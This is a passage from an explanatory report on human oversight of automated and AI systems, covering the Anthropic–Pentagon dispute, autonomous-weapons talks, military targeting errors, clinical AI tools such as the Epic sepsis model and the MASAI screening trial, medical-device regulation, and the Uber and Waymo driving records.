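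Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Pentagon that the short deadline raised serious questions about whether anyone had analysed the risks to American troops. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the previous revision as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS he was less concerned because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he thinks Congress should put the human role in decisions about force into law. A bipartisan House bill would do this by requiring a person to make the final decision whenever the military uses lethal force, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The Senate's defence bill would forbid using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but, like the directive, it doesn't explain what that judgment involves.

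### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring suppliers to allow "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic, which said its model Claude was the department's most widely used frontier model, refused to allow two uses: mass surveillance within the United States and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such weapons might be critical for national defence, but argued that today's frontier systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them.

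After Anthropic asked how the military was using Claude, Pentagon officials worried about depending on the company because it might try to restrict particular uses, according to press reports summarised by the Congressional Research Service. The same concern appears in NSPM-11, which requires that no company be able to disable or degrade an AI system that American forces rely on.

On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it. Anthropic challenged these measures in two courts on 9 March. A district court in California issued a preliminary injunction in its favour on 26 March, but on 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the measures while the case continued. The Congressional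 Research Service interprets that refusal as undoing the injunction. As of 21 April neither court had made a final decision on whether the government had acted lawfully. In June NSPM-11 told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, says this clause is widely seen as a response to the dispute.

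Both sides had reasonable concerns, but about different things. Amodei was concerned about how the models behave in untested conditions, and a rule that all uses must be lawful doesn't make a model more reliable. The Pentagon was concerned about who is in command. A supplier that could switch off a model during an operation would endanger troops, but commanders can plan around a limit written into the contract beforehand.

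The dispute also left out the military's main known use of Claude, which is decision support. Claude reportedly helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, and neither of Anthropic's two limits ruled out such use. The Pentagon is not publicly known to have put any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon.

### The case for a treaty

About 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organisations have called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, has asked governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wants binding rules that limit the types of target and where, for how long and at what scale the weapons may operate. The rules would also require that people can supervise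 the weapons and switch them off in time. Treaty supporters often call this kind of combination of limits and supervision "meaningful human control".

The ICRC argues that the law of war places its duties on people. A commander must judge whether an attack is aimed at a lawful target and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. A commander who doesn't know what a weapon will hit can't make either judgment.

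The US government opposes a ban on autonomous weapons. In a 2018 paper quoted in the Congressional Research Service's primer, it argues that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. US officials have also said that the country may have to build these weapons if its competitors do. Russia has argued in international talks that the existing law of war is sufficient and that each state should decide for itself how to keep control.

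The ICRC's worry would remain even if weapons became more accurate. A weapon could kill fewer civilians on average than a frightened gunner and still attack a funeral procession that resembles a military convoy. Limits on where and for how long the weapon operates reduce the risk of such mistakes by keeping it in places its users know something about. These limits would be hard to enforce, though, because a foreign inspector could not tell by looking at an Altius whether a person approves its attacks.

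Talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under a UN convention on conventional weapons that works by consensus, so a few governments can weaken any text. The talks stem from a 2013 decision and moved to a formal group of governmental experts in 2017. Just Security wrote in July 2026 that the talks had made modest progress but had not met their main goals, partly because governments disagreed about how to define the weapons. The Ukrainian outlet UNN reported in *США та росія послабили правила для бойового ШІ* (2026) that the draft lost its requirement that a person verify the target before a strike in September 2026, and its headline
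attributed the weakening to the United States and Russia.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Air defence offers an older record of people supervising automated weapons. The Patriot is an American missile system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can fire by itself while a crew watches. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles but also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

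The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait. The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The classification rules covered such missiles from around the world, and the board thought they should have been based on what Iraq actually had. The aircraft's identification signal was probably not working. The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had not prepared them to recognise false alarms.

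The second was a US Navy Hornet, which the system had classified as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the crew had been ordered only to ready their launchers, but the system was in automatic mode, so it fired.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised the largely automatic operation of the Patriot missile system and the training of crews to trust its software. It also noted that the many Patriots and aircraft in the area had created millions of chances for a radar to observe a friendly aircraft. Even at a rate of one fatal error per million observations, a war with two million observations would produce about two fatal errors.

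Engineers wrote the Patriot's rules, so these were not failures of a learned system, but the crews were in much the same position as people overseeing one. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute, long enough to withhold fire, but most of what they knew about the target came from the machine they were supposed to check. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, describes how the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged in 1983 that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false. Petrov later explained that a real attack would hardly have consisted of a handful of missiles. Unlike the Patriot crew, he had a reason to doubt the computer that did not depend on the computer itself.

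### Decision support in Gaza and Iran

Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapons, so it does not cover a program that just draws up a list of targets. An approved list can be wrong because a record is out of date, because the program draws a false conclusion from good data, or because people approve the list too quickly to notice a mistake. Press reports often describe all three causes as "AI error".

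Lavender is an Israeli system that, according to a 2024 investigation by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, marked people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups. The investigation relied on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. They said that the system had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people, and that a check of a sample had found it wrong in about 10% of cases. They also said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a person before approving a bombing. The Israeli military denied that it used an AI system to identify militants, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The military therefore does not dispute that the system exists, but the claims about its role in marking people and its error rate rest on the officers' accounts.

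If those accounts are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been marked wrongly, and the human check could have caught few of these mistakes. The officers said they mainly confirmed that the target was a man. This check would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man confused with another of the same name. Some errors reportedly involved people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant, which is a problem of old data rather than faulty inference. The approvals were also quick because commanders allowed it, not because software limited the time.

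On the first day of the war with Iran, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating and NOTUS both report that the likely cause was outdated data that still labelled the school as a military facility. If so, a program that worked perfectly would have made the same recommendation. It is still unclear what part Maven played, and no public evidence shows that a model misread anything.

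Haste may have contributed. The school was one of about 1,000 targets that American forces struck that day, or one every 86 seconds. If an analyst needs ten minutes to compare a target's file with a recent satellite picture, 21 people could check 1,000 targets in an eight-hour day. Analysts can also check fixed buildings before the war begins. Lack of time therefore doesn't seem a good reason for not checking, although a recent picture might not have revealed the school.

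In the third case, CNN reported in September 2026 that American forces had been preparing to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. An analyst using AI had written an intelligence report that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN's sources called the report "entirely false". Military planes were already in the air when someone discovered the error, and one source believed the incident had almost started a war. As Keating notes, CNN's account doesn't explain how the analyst used AI or how the error was discovered. The model may have invented the cargo, or the analyst may have misread a correct answer.

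| Case | Outdated data | Model error | Human haste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender | Reported for some phones | Reported, about 10% of people marked | Reported, about 20 seconds per person |
| Minab school | Reported as the likely cause | No public evidence | Possible, with 1,000 targets in a day |
| Chinese ship | Unknown | Possible | Possible, since planes took off before anyone found the error |

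Keating cites a Bloomberg report that Palantir, the company behind Maven, changed the system after Minab so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. This should help with old records if newer intelligence exists, but it would not help an officer who has only 20 seconds. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that AI also shortens the time people have to intervene, so human approval may not amount to control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The automation-bias experiments in medicine support that warning, and the doctors in them were under far less pressure.

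Some proposals would close the gap in the rules. The House version of the defence bill would extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, which one analyst in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* calls a "big change". CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain, from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. Either change would subject software like Maven to testing requirements. But if the revised directive still required only "appropriate" judgment, a 20-second approval might satisfy it.

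### An enemy who causes the shift

A hospital's new scanner is not trying to deceive the diagnostic tool. An enemy has every reason to find the inputs that a military system handles worst and to produce more of them. As with the test cars in snow, a system's overall failure rate averages its rates $p_c$ in different conditions, weighted by their shares $w_c$. In war the enemy can influence the shares, and in the worst case puts all the weight on the condition with the highest failure rate:

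$$\max_{w} \sum_c w_c\, p_c = \max_c p_c$$

Suppose a system misidentifies 1% of ordinary vehicles but 50% of those covered by an unusual kind of netting, and one vehicle in a thousand has this netting. Its average error rate is about 1.05%, and it would look excellent in a test. Once the enemy discovers the weakness and covers every vehicle with the netting, the error rate rises to 50%.

Simple inputs can defeat an AI system. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Scharre describes a test in which engineers from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent six days with a group of US Marines training a system to detect people. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the system undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The system had learned to detect people walking, so it missed them, although a human guard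 would have spotted the box at once.

Besides hiding from a weapon, an enemy can try to make it fire at the wrong target. Gallego points out that a single accident could lead a host country to restrict American bases or flights, which gives adversaries a motive to cause one deliberately. An enemy might, for example, imitate a missile launcher's radar signature next to a hospital. A runtime monitor offers limited protection against this, because the enemy will look for inputs that the monitor also classifies as familiar.

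Directive 3000.09 rightly requires tests against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", but testers have to guess what those countermeasures will be, and an enemy may think of others.

Data from actual fighting would be the best check on a military AI system, but they are scarce. Wars are rare and differ from one another. After a strike on a vehicle, often nobody can establish who was in it, whereas a hospital can usually confirm a diagnosis with later tests. Armies keep their results secret, so other users and outside researchers cannot learn from them. The data also become outdated quickly, because enemies change their behaviour once they learn how a weapon works.

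An army would need about 3,000 independent engagements without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that a weapon attacks the wrong target less than once in 1,000 engagements, by the same calculation used earlier for cars. Even if all 11 Patriot engagements in 2003 had been correct, the true error rate could still have been as high as 24%. Simulations and exercises can supply more trials, and NSPM-11 proposes an AI test range if Congress funds it. Such trials only show how a weapon performs against the enemy its testers imagined, so a good result should lead to a cautious first deployment rather than general approval.

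### When there is no time or no radio link

The strongest military argument against requiring human approval is that it is sometimes impossible. An attack may come too fast, or the enemy may jam the radio link between a weapon and its operator. A force that insists on approval would then lose its ship or its drones. How far this is true depends on the mission:

| Mission | Time to decide | What jamming prevents | What people can still control |
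|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting down missiles aimed at a ship | Seconds | Little, since the crew is on board | When the weapon is switched on |
| Attacking a target that an operator has picked | Minutes or more before launch | Calling the weapon off | The target, the area and a time limit |
| Searching an area for moving vehicles | Often seconds after each find | Approving what the weapon finds | The area, the types of target and whether to launch |
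| Striking buildings on a planned list | Days or longer | Little before launch | Every target |

The speed of incoming missiles justifies automatic fire in missile defence, because a crew with two or three seconds to react cannot approve each shot. The risk of firing on something harmless is also fairly low for a warship, since few harmless objects fly at one at high speed. The risk is higher near an airport or in skies full of friendly aircraft, as in Iraq in 2003, so the crew should keep the automatic mode off for longer in those settings.

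Jamming matters most after launch. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small drones in Operation Spiderweb. According to Just Security, operators selected the groups of targets on their screens, and software on each drone could finish the attack if the signal failed. A person had therefore approved the targets, although nobody could recall a drone that had lost its link. This removed little human control, because an airfield target such as a parked bomber rarely changes within minutes. Jamming is a good reason to let a weapon complete an approved attack, but not to let it choose its own targets.

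Humans cannot approve an attack when a weapon has to search for moving targets without a communications link. Russia has reportedly used a drone called the V2U in this way since February 2025, and Ukrainian intelligence describes it as autonomous. The military need is real, but the drone may encounter tractors, ambulances and refugees' cars as well as tanks, under conditions its enemy has arranged, and nobody can stop it. An army could limit such drones to areas that civilians have left and have them land or return if they find no target. If it cannot keep civilians out of the search area, the inability to get human approval is a reason not to launch.

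None of this justifies rushing the approval of strikes on buildings, where the attacker usually chooses the time, or acting on an unchecked report about a ship, which takes hours or days to reach port. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that Congress set a minimum decision window for autonomous lethal attacks. A single window for every mission would rule out defence against missiles unless the law exempted it. A minimum time per target would suit planned strikes better, but the proposal would miss these strikes if it covered only autonomous weapons. More time would also not be enough on its own, because an officer given ten minutes and the same outdated file would probably still approve the strike on the school.

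## Medicine

Medical researchers have a much better chance than military researchers of measuring how well AI tools work and how well people oversee them, because later tests usually confirm or correct a diagnosis. Some have made these measurements, but hundreds of hospitals have also relied on a tool before anyone outside the company that made it had properly tested it.

### From flagging a scan to acting alone

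The more of the work an AI tool does, the less a clinician sees of what it got wrong. Four American examples show the range:

| Tool | What it does | Who checks the result | If the tool misses something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaida BrainCT-ICH | Flags head scans with signs of a bleed | A radiologist reads every scan | The patient waits longer |
| Northwestern Medicine's report generator | Drafts a report on an X-ray | A radiologist edits and signs every draft | The radiologist may sign an incomplete report |
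| LumineticsCore | Detects eye disease caused by diabetes | Nobody, if the result is negative | The disease goes untreated for at least a year |
| Doctronic's pilot in Utah | Renews prescriptions | Doctors, for the first 250 renewals in each group of drugs | The patient keeps taking an unsuitable drug |

A tool that drafts a diagnosis shows the radiologist its conclusion before she has reached her own. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI-Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (2025), Jonathan Huang and colleagues compared almost 12,000 X-ray readings that started from an AI draft with the same number that did not. Radiologists took an average of 160 seconds with a draft and 189 without one. Peers who reviewed 800 of the reports found no difference in accuracy, though a sample of that size could miss a small rise in errors. It is also unclear whether the radiologists saved time by typing less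 or by examining the images less closely.

In 2018 LumineticsCore became the first AI diagnostic device to get the FDA's authorisation for use without a clinician interpreting its result. Staff at an ordinary doctor's practice photograph the patient's retinas, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year. In the trial behind the authorisation, which analysed 819 people with diabetes, it caught about 87% of those with diabetic eye disease and cleared about 90% of those without it. About 4% of its negative results were wrong. Those errors are tolerable mainly because the disease usually develops slowly and many people with diabetes would otherwise skip their yearly eye examination.

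People control this tool almost entirely indirectly, by limiting its use to adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with the eye disease. The main direct safeguard is that the software defers when it rates a photograph as too poor to grade.

Deferral can burden patients, as Google found when it tried a similar system in Thai clinics. The system rejected about a fifth of the first 1,838 images, often because nurses had taken them in poorly lit rooms. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist elsewhere, even when the nurse could see nothing wrong. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) includes the Thai programme among cases that show how unclear responsibility for clinical AI can be. It was safe for the software to reject poor images, but someone still had to be responsible for the lighting and for getting patients to a specialist.

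In January 2026 Utah went further and let Doctronic pilot an AI system that renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The system can't start new treatments, and the list excludes drugs with a high risk of abuse. Once doctors have reviewed the first 250 renewals in a group of drugs, the system can issue the rest alone. By the calculation used earlier for cars, 250 renewals without a mistake are still compatible with an error rate of 1.2%. The review is also unlikely to include rare cases, such as a combination of drugs that one patient in 5,000 takes.

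### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if they get antibiotics early. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, built a model that repeatedly calculates each patient's risk of sepsis from data already in the record. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan then tested it on 38,455 stays in their own hospital (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021).

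Epic's documents listed an AUROC of 76% to 83% for its sepsis model, meaning that a patient with sepsis would get a higher score than one without it about four times in five. At Michigan the figure was 63%. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, and it missed another 1,709 cases. Only 183 alerts concerned patients with sepsis whom doctors had not already treated in time. Doctors would have had to respond to about 38 alerts to help one patient they had overlooked.

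The two evaluations defined sepsis differently, so distribution shift doesn't explain the whole gap. A 2023 study by Patrick Lyons and colleagues gives better evidence of a shift because it applied one definition at nine hospitals in a single network. The model's AUROC ranged from 55% to 73% across them, so a hospital could not have relied even on a result from another hospital in the network.

The COVID-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients in hospitals everywhere at once. At 24 American hospitals, the number of sepsis alerts rose by 43% in early 2020 while the number of patients fell by 35%. This was partly a concept shift, because COVID-19 causes fever and fast breathing, which made the same readings weaker evidence of bacterial sepsis. Clinicians at Michigan noticed the excess alerts, and the hospital's AI committee switched the model off in April 2020. Oversight worked in this case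 because false alarms annoy people. A shift that reduced the number of alerts would have been much harder to notice.

Newer evaluations are mixed. Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024) studied 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan and found that before doctors suspected sepsis, the model's AUROC was about 50%, the same as guessing. Much of its apparent skill came from records of what doctors had already done, such as ordering a blood test for infection. This shortcut learning makes the tool least useful for the patients whom doctors have overlooked.

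A randomised trial in a Cleveland emergency department nevertheless found a benefit. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) sent the model's alerts to doctors and a pharmacist for half of about 600 patients. Those patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the other patients. An alert with little new information can still help if it prompts someone to act on a suspicion. Epic has since revised the model and advises hospitals to train it on their own patients before use. This deals with differences between hospitals, but it means each hospital has a different model to test.

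### The Swedish screening trial

The strongest evidence that AI helps patients comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden with 105,934 women. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. For half the women, an AI system scored each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas. Radiologists still read every mammogram and made every decision to recall a woman.

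The main question was whether AI-supported mammography screening would lead to more interval cancers, which women discover between screenings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept an increase of up to 20%. The confidence interval excludes increases above 18%, so the trial shows that screening with AI is not much worse by this measure. The difference could be due to chance, so the trial doesn't support AusDoc's headline that AI reduces interval cancers by 12%.

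Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds, did improve. If screening finds $D$ cancers and another $I$ appear in the interval, then

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{D}{D+I}$$

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI, or $338/(338+82)$, and 73.8% without it, or $262/(262+93)$. Both groups had the same rate of false alarms, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI.

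The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer found between screenings, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have become dangerous later, so finding them early helps, but others might never have harmed the woman. The interval cancers in the AI group included fewer large tumours (38 against 48), which is encouraging, but the trial has not shown that fewer women die.

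The trial also used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, in a country where radiologists were familiar with screening. A clinic with different machines would be relying on generalisation, and the trial did not test dropping the remaining radiologist.

Few other tools have such evidence. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found registered prospective trials for only 34 of the AI devices the FDA had cleared or approved by December 2025. Three had studies that measured results such as deaths, illness or readmissions. The search may have missed trials that did not name the device, but the conclusion would change only if it had missed hundreds.

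### What regulators can use

Regulators approve a medical device for an intended use, such as flagging possible bleeds on adults' head scans for a radiologist to review. Most AI devices reach the United States market after their makers show substantial equivalence to an existing device. This is faster than a trial, and Lunde lists it among the reasons so few companies run trials. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* warns hospitals not to treat such an authorisation as sufficient evidence that a tool is safe in their own setting.

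Retraining a network after approval changes the device, and a significant change normally needs a new submission. To avoid this, a company can have the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The plan has to describe the intended changes, explain how the company will make and test each one, and assess the risks. The maker of the head-scan tool could, for example, plan to add training scans from a fourth make of scanner and to release the new version only if it still catches at least 87% of bleeds. It could not use the plan to turn the tool into a tumour detector.

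Such plans are a sensible answer to distribution shift, because they let a company correct a known weakness quickly. But they depend on the tests they include. With 100 bleeds in the test set, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so a version whose true detection rate is only 82% could easily pass. The plans also cover only the changes the company foresaw.

Some software needs no approval. A 2016 American law exempts decision support for health professionals if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, so the head-scan tool doesn't qualify. It must work from medical information of the kind clinicians normally discuss, and it must only support their decisions. Clinicians must also be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA previously expected such software to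 give a list of options. Since revising its guidance in January 2026, it doesn't intend to enforce its device rules when otherwise exempt software gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate.

The last condition exempts software because a clinician can check it, which makes human oversight the main safeguard. But the heart-sound study showed that people who can check a recommendation may still miss a mistake in it. Mistakes are probably harder to catch when the software gives a single recommendation, because a list at least reminds the reader that there are alternatives. The exemption is easier to defend for a dosing rule that a doctor can recalculate than for a model that generates its own explanations.

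### Oversight after launch

Device makers have to tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused. This reporting works poorly for missed diagnoses, because when both the tool and a tired radiologist miss a bleed, it looks like ordinary human error. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* therefore recommends that hospitals track a tool's accuracy, its results in different groups of patients and how often clinicians override it.

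Hospitals may not be doing this. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after launch. Yesil concludes that oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live". This goes too far, because a study may leave out formal oversight that exists, and doctors may oversee a tool informally. The review is also small. Even if the 12 studies were a random sample and none of the tools had formal oversight, up to 22% of all deployments could still have it. Even 22% would be low, though, which fits the history of the sepsis model.

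One easy method of oversight is to examine the cases in which clinicians and the tool disagree. An NHS trust did this when it introduced a fracture-detection tool, and *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps Into a Deployment-Derived AI Readiness Preimplementation Checklist* describes how staff turned the problems they found into a checklist for later projects. Examining disagreements can't reveal fractures that both the tool and the clinician missed. To find those, someone has to follow up patients whom both had cleared.

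### A model that answers any question

A device can be approved for a single intended use only if it has one. British law defines a device's intended purpose by what the manufacturer claims about its function, users and clinical setting. A company that sells a general-purpose model without medical claims can therefore stay outside device law, even if thousands of people ask the model about chest pain every day. The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) reports that patients already use AI tools to interpret symptoms before they see a doctor, and that much of this use happens outside formal governance.

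*Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, from the British medical device regulator, the MHRA, describes how companies, clinicians and MHRA staff tried to decide in February 2026 when software becomes a medical device or moves to a higher risk class. They discussed two products based on language models. TORTUS listens to consultations and writes the clinical notes. Its maker has registered it in the lowest risk class, but it would probably move to a higher class if it began to suggest diagnoses. Numan sells a health coach called Nu as a wellness product. The participants thought Nu could become a medical device once it interpreted a customer's own blood tests.

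The participants also thought that "You have this disease" would count as medical advice, while "You may have this disease" would leave the decision to the user. This seems a weak test, because a worried patient could react to both sentences in the same way, and a developer could switch from one to the other without changing the model's accuracy. The participants also made a better suggestion, that the product's actual functions and risks should decide whether it is a medical device, whatever its maker claims or disclaims.

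Strict rules for medical products can backfire. If Nu refuses to explain a blood test, the customer can paste the results into a general chatbot that will explain them. The participants recommended that unregulated models stop giving medical advice, but that would be hard to enforce and would deprive people who can't easily see a doctor of useful information.

Approval for an intended use can still work for a product that a company builds on a general-purpose model, because the company can restrict the product to stated tasks and patients, and a regulator can test both its answers and its refusals. The model itself has no defined group of patients from which to draw a test sample. An intended use such as "answers medical questions" covers a rash in an adult and a seizure in a newborn, and an average score over both is a poor guide to performance on either. Regulators examine doctors' general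 knowledge and then make new doctors work under supervision, rather than approving them for a list of questions. A British commission has proposed something similar for AI.

### The UK National Commission

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025, with two practising doctors as chair and deputy chair. The MHRA published the commission's final report, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), on 10 September 2026. The report starts from the view that any technology has to prove its worth and that the benefits should reach everyone, not just the majority.

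The most important recommendation in MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) is staged authorisation, under which new models would start with close supervision and tight limits and gain fuller authorisation as they proved safe in practice. The Commission also recommends monitoring throughout a device's working life, a public source of information on the safety of each device, and stronger enforcement powers for the regulator.

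HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that many AI products are in the lowest risk class because their makers put them there, and that the Commission thinks some need more scrutiny before use. The Commission also wants the MHRA to be able to authorise planned changes in advance, much as the FDA does. It recommends that contracts between manufacturers and hospitals state who controls which risks, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". This would help keep clinicians from becoming a moral crumple zone.

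These proposals match the requirements for control fairly well. Supervised early use produces evidence under stated conditions, monitoring gives someone a chance to notice a shift, and contracts name the people responsible. The Commission also recommends guidance for manufacturers on human factors, such as how people actually use a device. *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports that England's health safety investigators welcome this guidance.

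Supervision during the first stage will help only if supervisors can catch mistakes. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from ai@cam at the University of Cambridge, warns that a person can remain responsible for a decision that the system has in practice already made. A hospital with an L-plate tool will therefore need staff to measure what share of the tool's mistakes its supervisors catch. Jennifer Dixon, head of the Health Foundation, the Commission's research partner, told the MHRA that the real test is whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the necessary scale. The government has promised a formal response to the recommendations.

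### Delay against weak oversight

Alastair Denniston, the commission's chair, argues in *The future regulation of AI in healthcare* that people do not try to live in "absolute safety". Waiting for proof also harms people. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026. If the small difference in interval cancers is real, screening without AI during those years led to about 210 extra interval cancers per million women screened. Nobody can identify these women, whereas a patient harmed by an AI tool can complain, which may push regulators towards too much caution.

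Whether a hospital should test a tool before using it depends largely on how soon it would notice a failure. Suppose a tool prevents $B$ deaths a year if it works in that hospital and causes $H$ extra deaths a year if it doesn't, and the chance that it doesn't is $p$. A local test that delays its use by $d$ years is worthwhile if

$$p\,H\,T > (1-p)\,B\,d$$

where $T$ is the time in years before anyone would notice the failure without the test. Take $B = 6$, $H = 3$, $p = 0.2$ and a test of three months. The delay costs 1.2 deaths on average. If nobody would notice a failure for four years, skipping the test costs 2.4 deaths, so the hospital should test first. If good monitoring would reveal it in six months, skipping the test costs only 0.3, and waiting does more harm. The two options break even at two years.

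The figures are invented, and the formula assumes that the test never misses a failure, but the example shows why staged use with real monitoring can be better than either a long wait or an unsupervised launch. Hospitals can also shorten $d$ by running a tool on last year's scans, for which they know the answers. Michigan's test of the sepsis model used old records and put no patient at risk. Such tests can't replace monitoring, because they don't show how doctors will respond to the tool or how well it will work after a change of scanner.

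For a tool that acts alone, $T$ could be very long, because no clinician will come across its misses during routine work. An eye specialist could look for them by grading a random 300 of LumineticsCore's negative results each year. At the error rate in its trial, she would find about 13 patients with the disease. If she found 30, and the patients were similar to those in the trial, the clinics would have good reason to stop using the tool until someone found the cause.

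## Road vehicles and aircraft

Companies mainly use two designs for automated driving. In driver assistance (Level 2 on the scale of the engineering body SAE International), the car steers and brakes, but a person has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. In a driverless service (Level 4), nobody in the car has that job, and people oversee the cars through testing, operating limits and remote staff. Level 3 cars, which are rare, drive themselves in stated conditions but can signal the person in the driver's seat to take over.

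### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018 Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car hit and killed her. Uber was developing a driverless taxi, but during tests an employee sat behind the wheel and watched the road, so safety depended on a supervising driver, as it does with driver assistance. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds in its 2019 report:

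| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected an object and labelled it a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Labelled it a bicycle |
| 1.2 | Predicted a collision but held back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to slow the car |

The software did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a marked crossing. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not work out that Herzberg was walking into the car's path. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before hard braking to avoid reacting to false alarms, and it had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. The car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 23 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. Braking at 6 metres per second squared from that point would have cut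 the impact speed from 39 mph to about 22 mph.

Uber relied on the driver to cover these gaps, but she was watching a television show and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her distraction as the probable cause but also criticised Uber's risk assessment and supervision of its drivers. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one some months earlier, and managers rarely checked the recordings from the driver-facing camera. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

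The software gave her no warning until a fifth of a second before impact, so only continuous attention could have helped. Few people can keep that up for hours while a car drives well. Drivers of ordinary Level 2 cars have the same difficulty. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, an American research institute funded by insurers, warns that supervising is monotonous and that many drivers trust the technology too much. Carmakers can use a camera to check that drivers are looking at the road, but not whether they would notice a hazard.

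### How Waymo compares with human drivers

The best evidence on driverless cars comes from Waymo, which publishes a comparison with human drivers. It covers 271.3 million miles without a driver, up to June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo estimates how many crashes average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and counts its own crashes regardless of who was at fault:

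| Outcome | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

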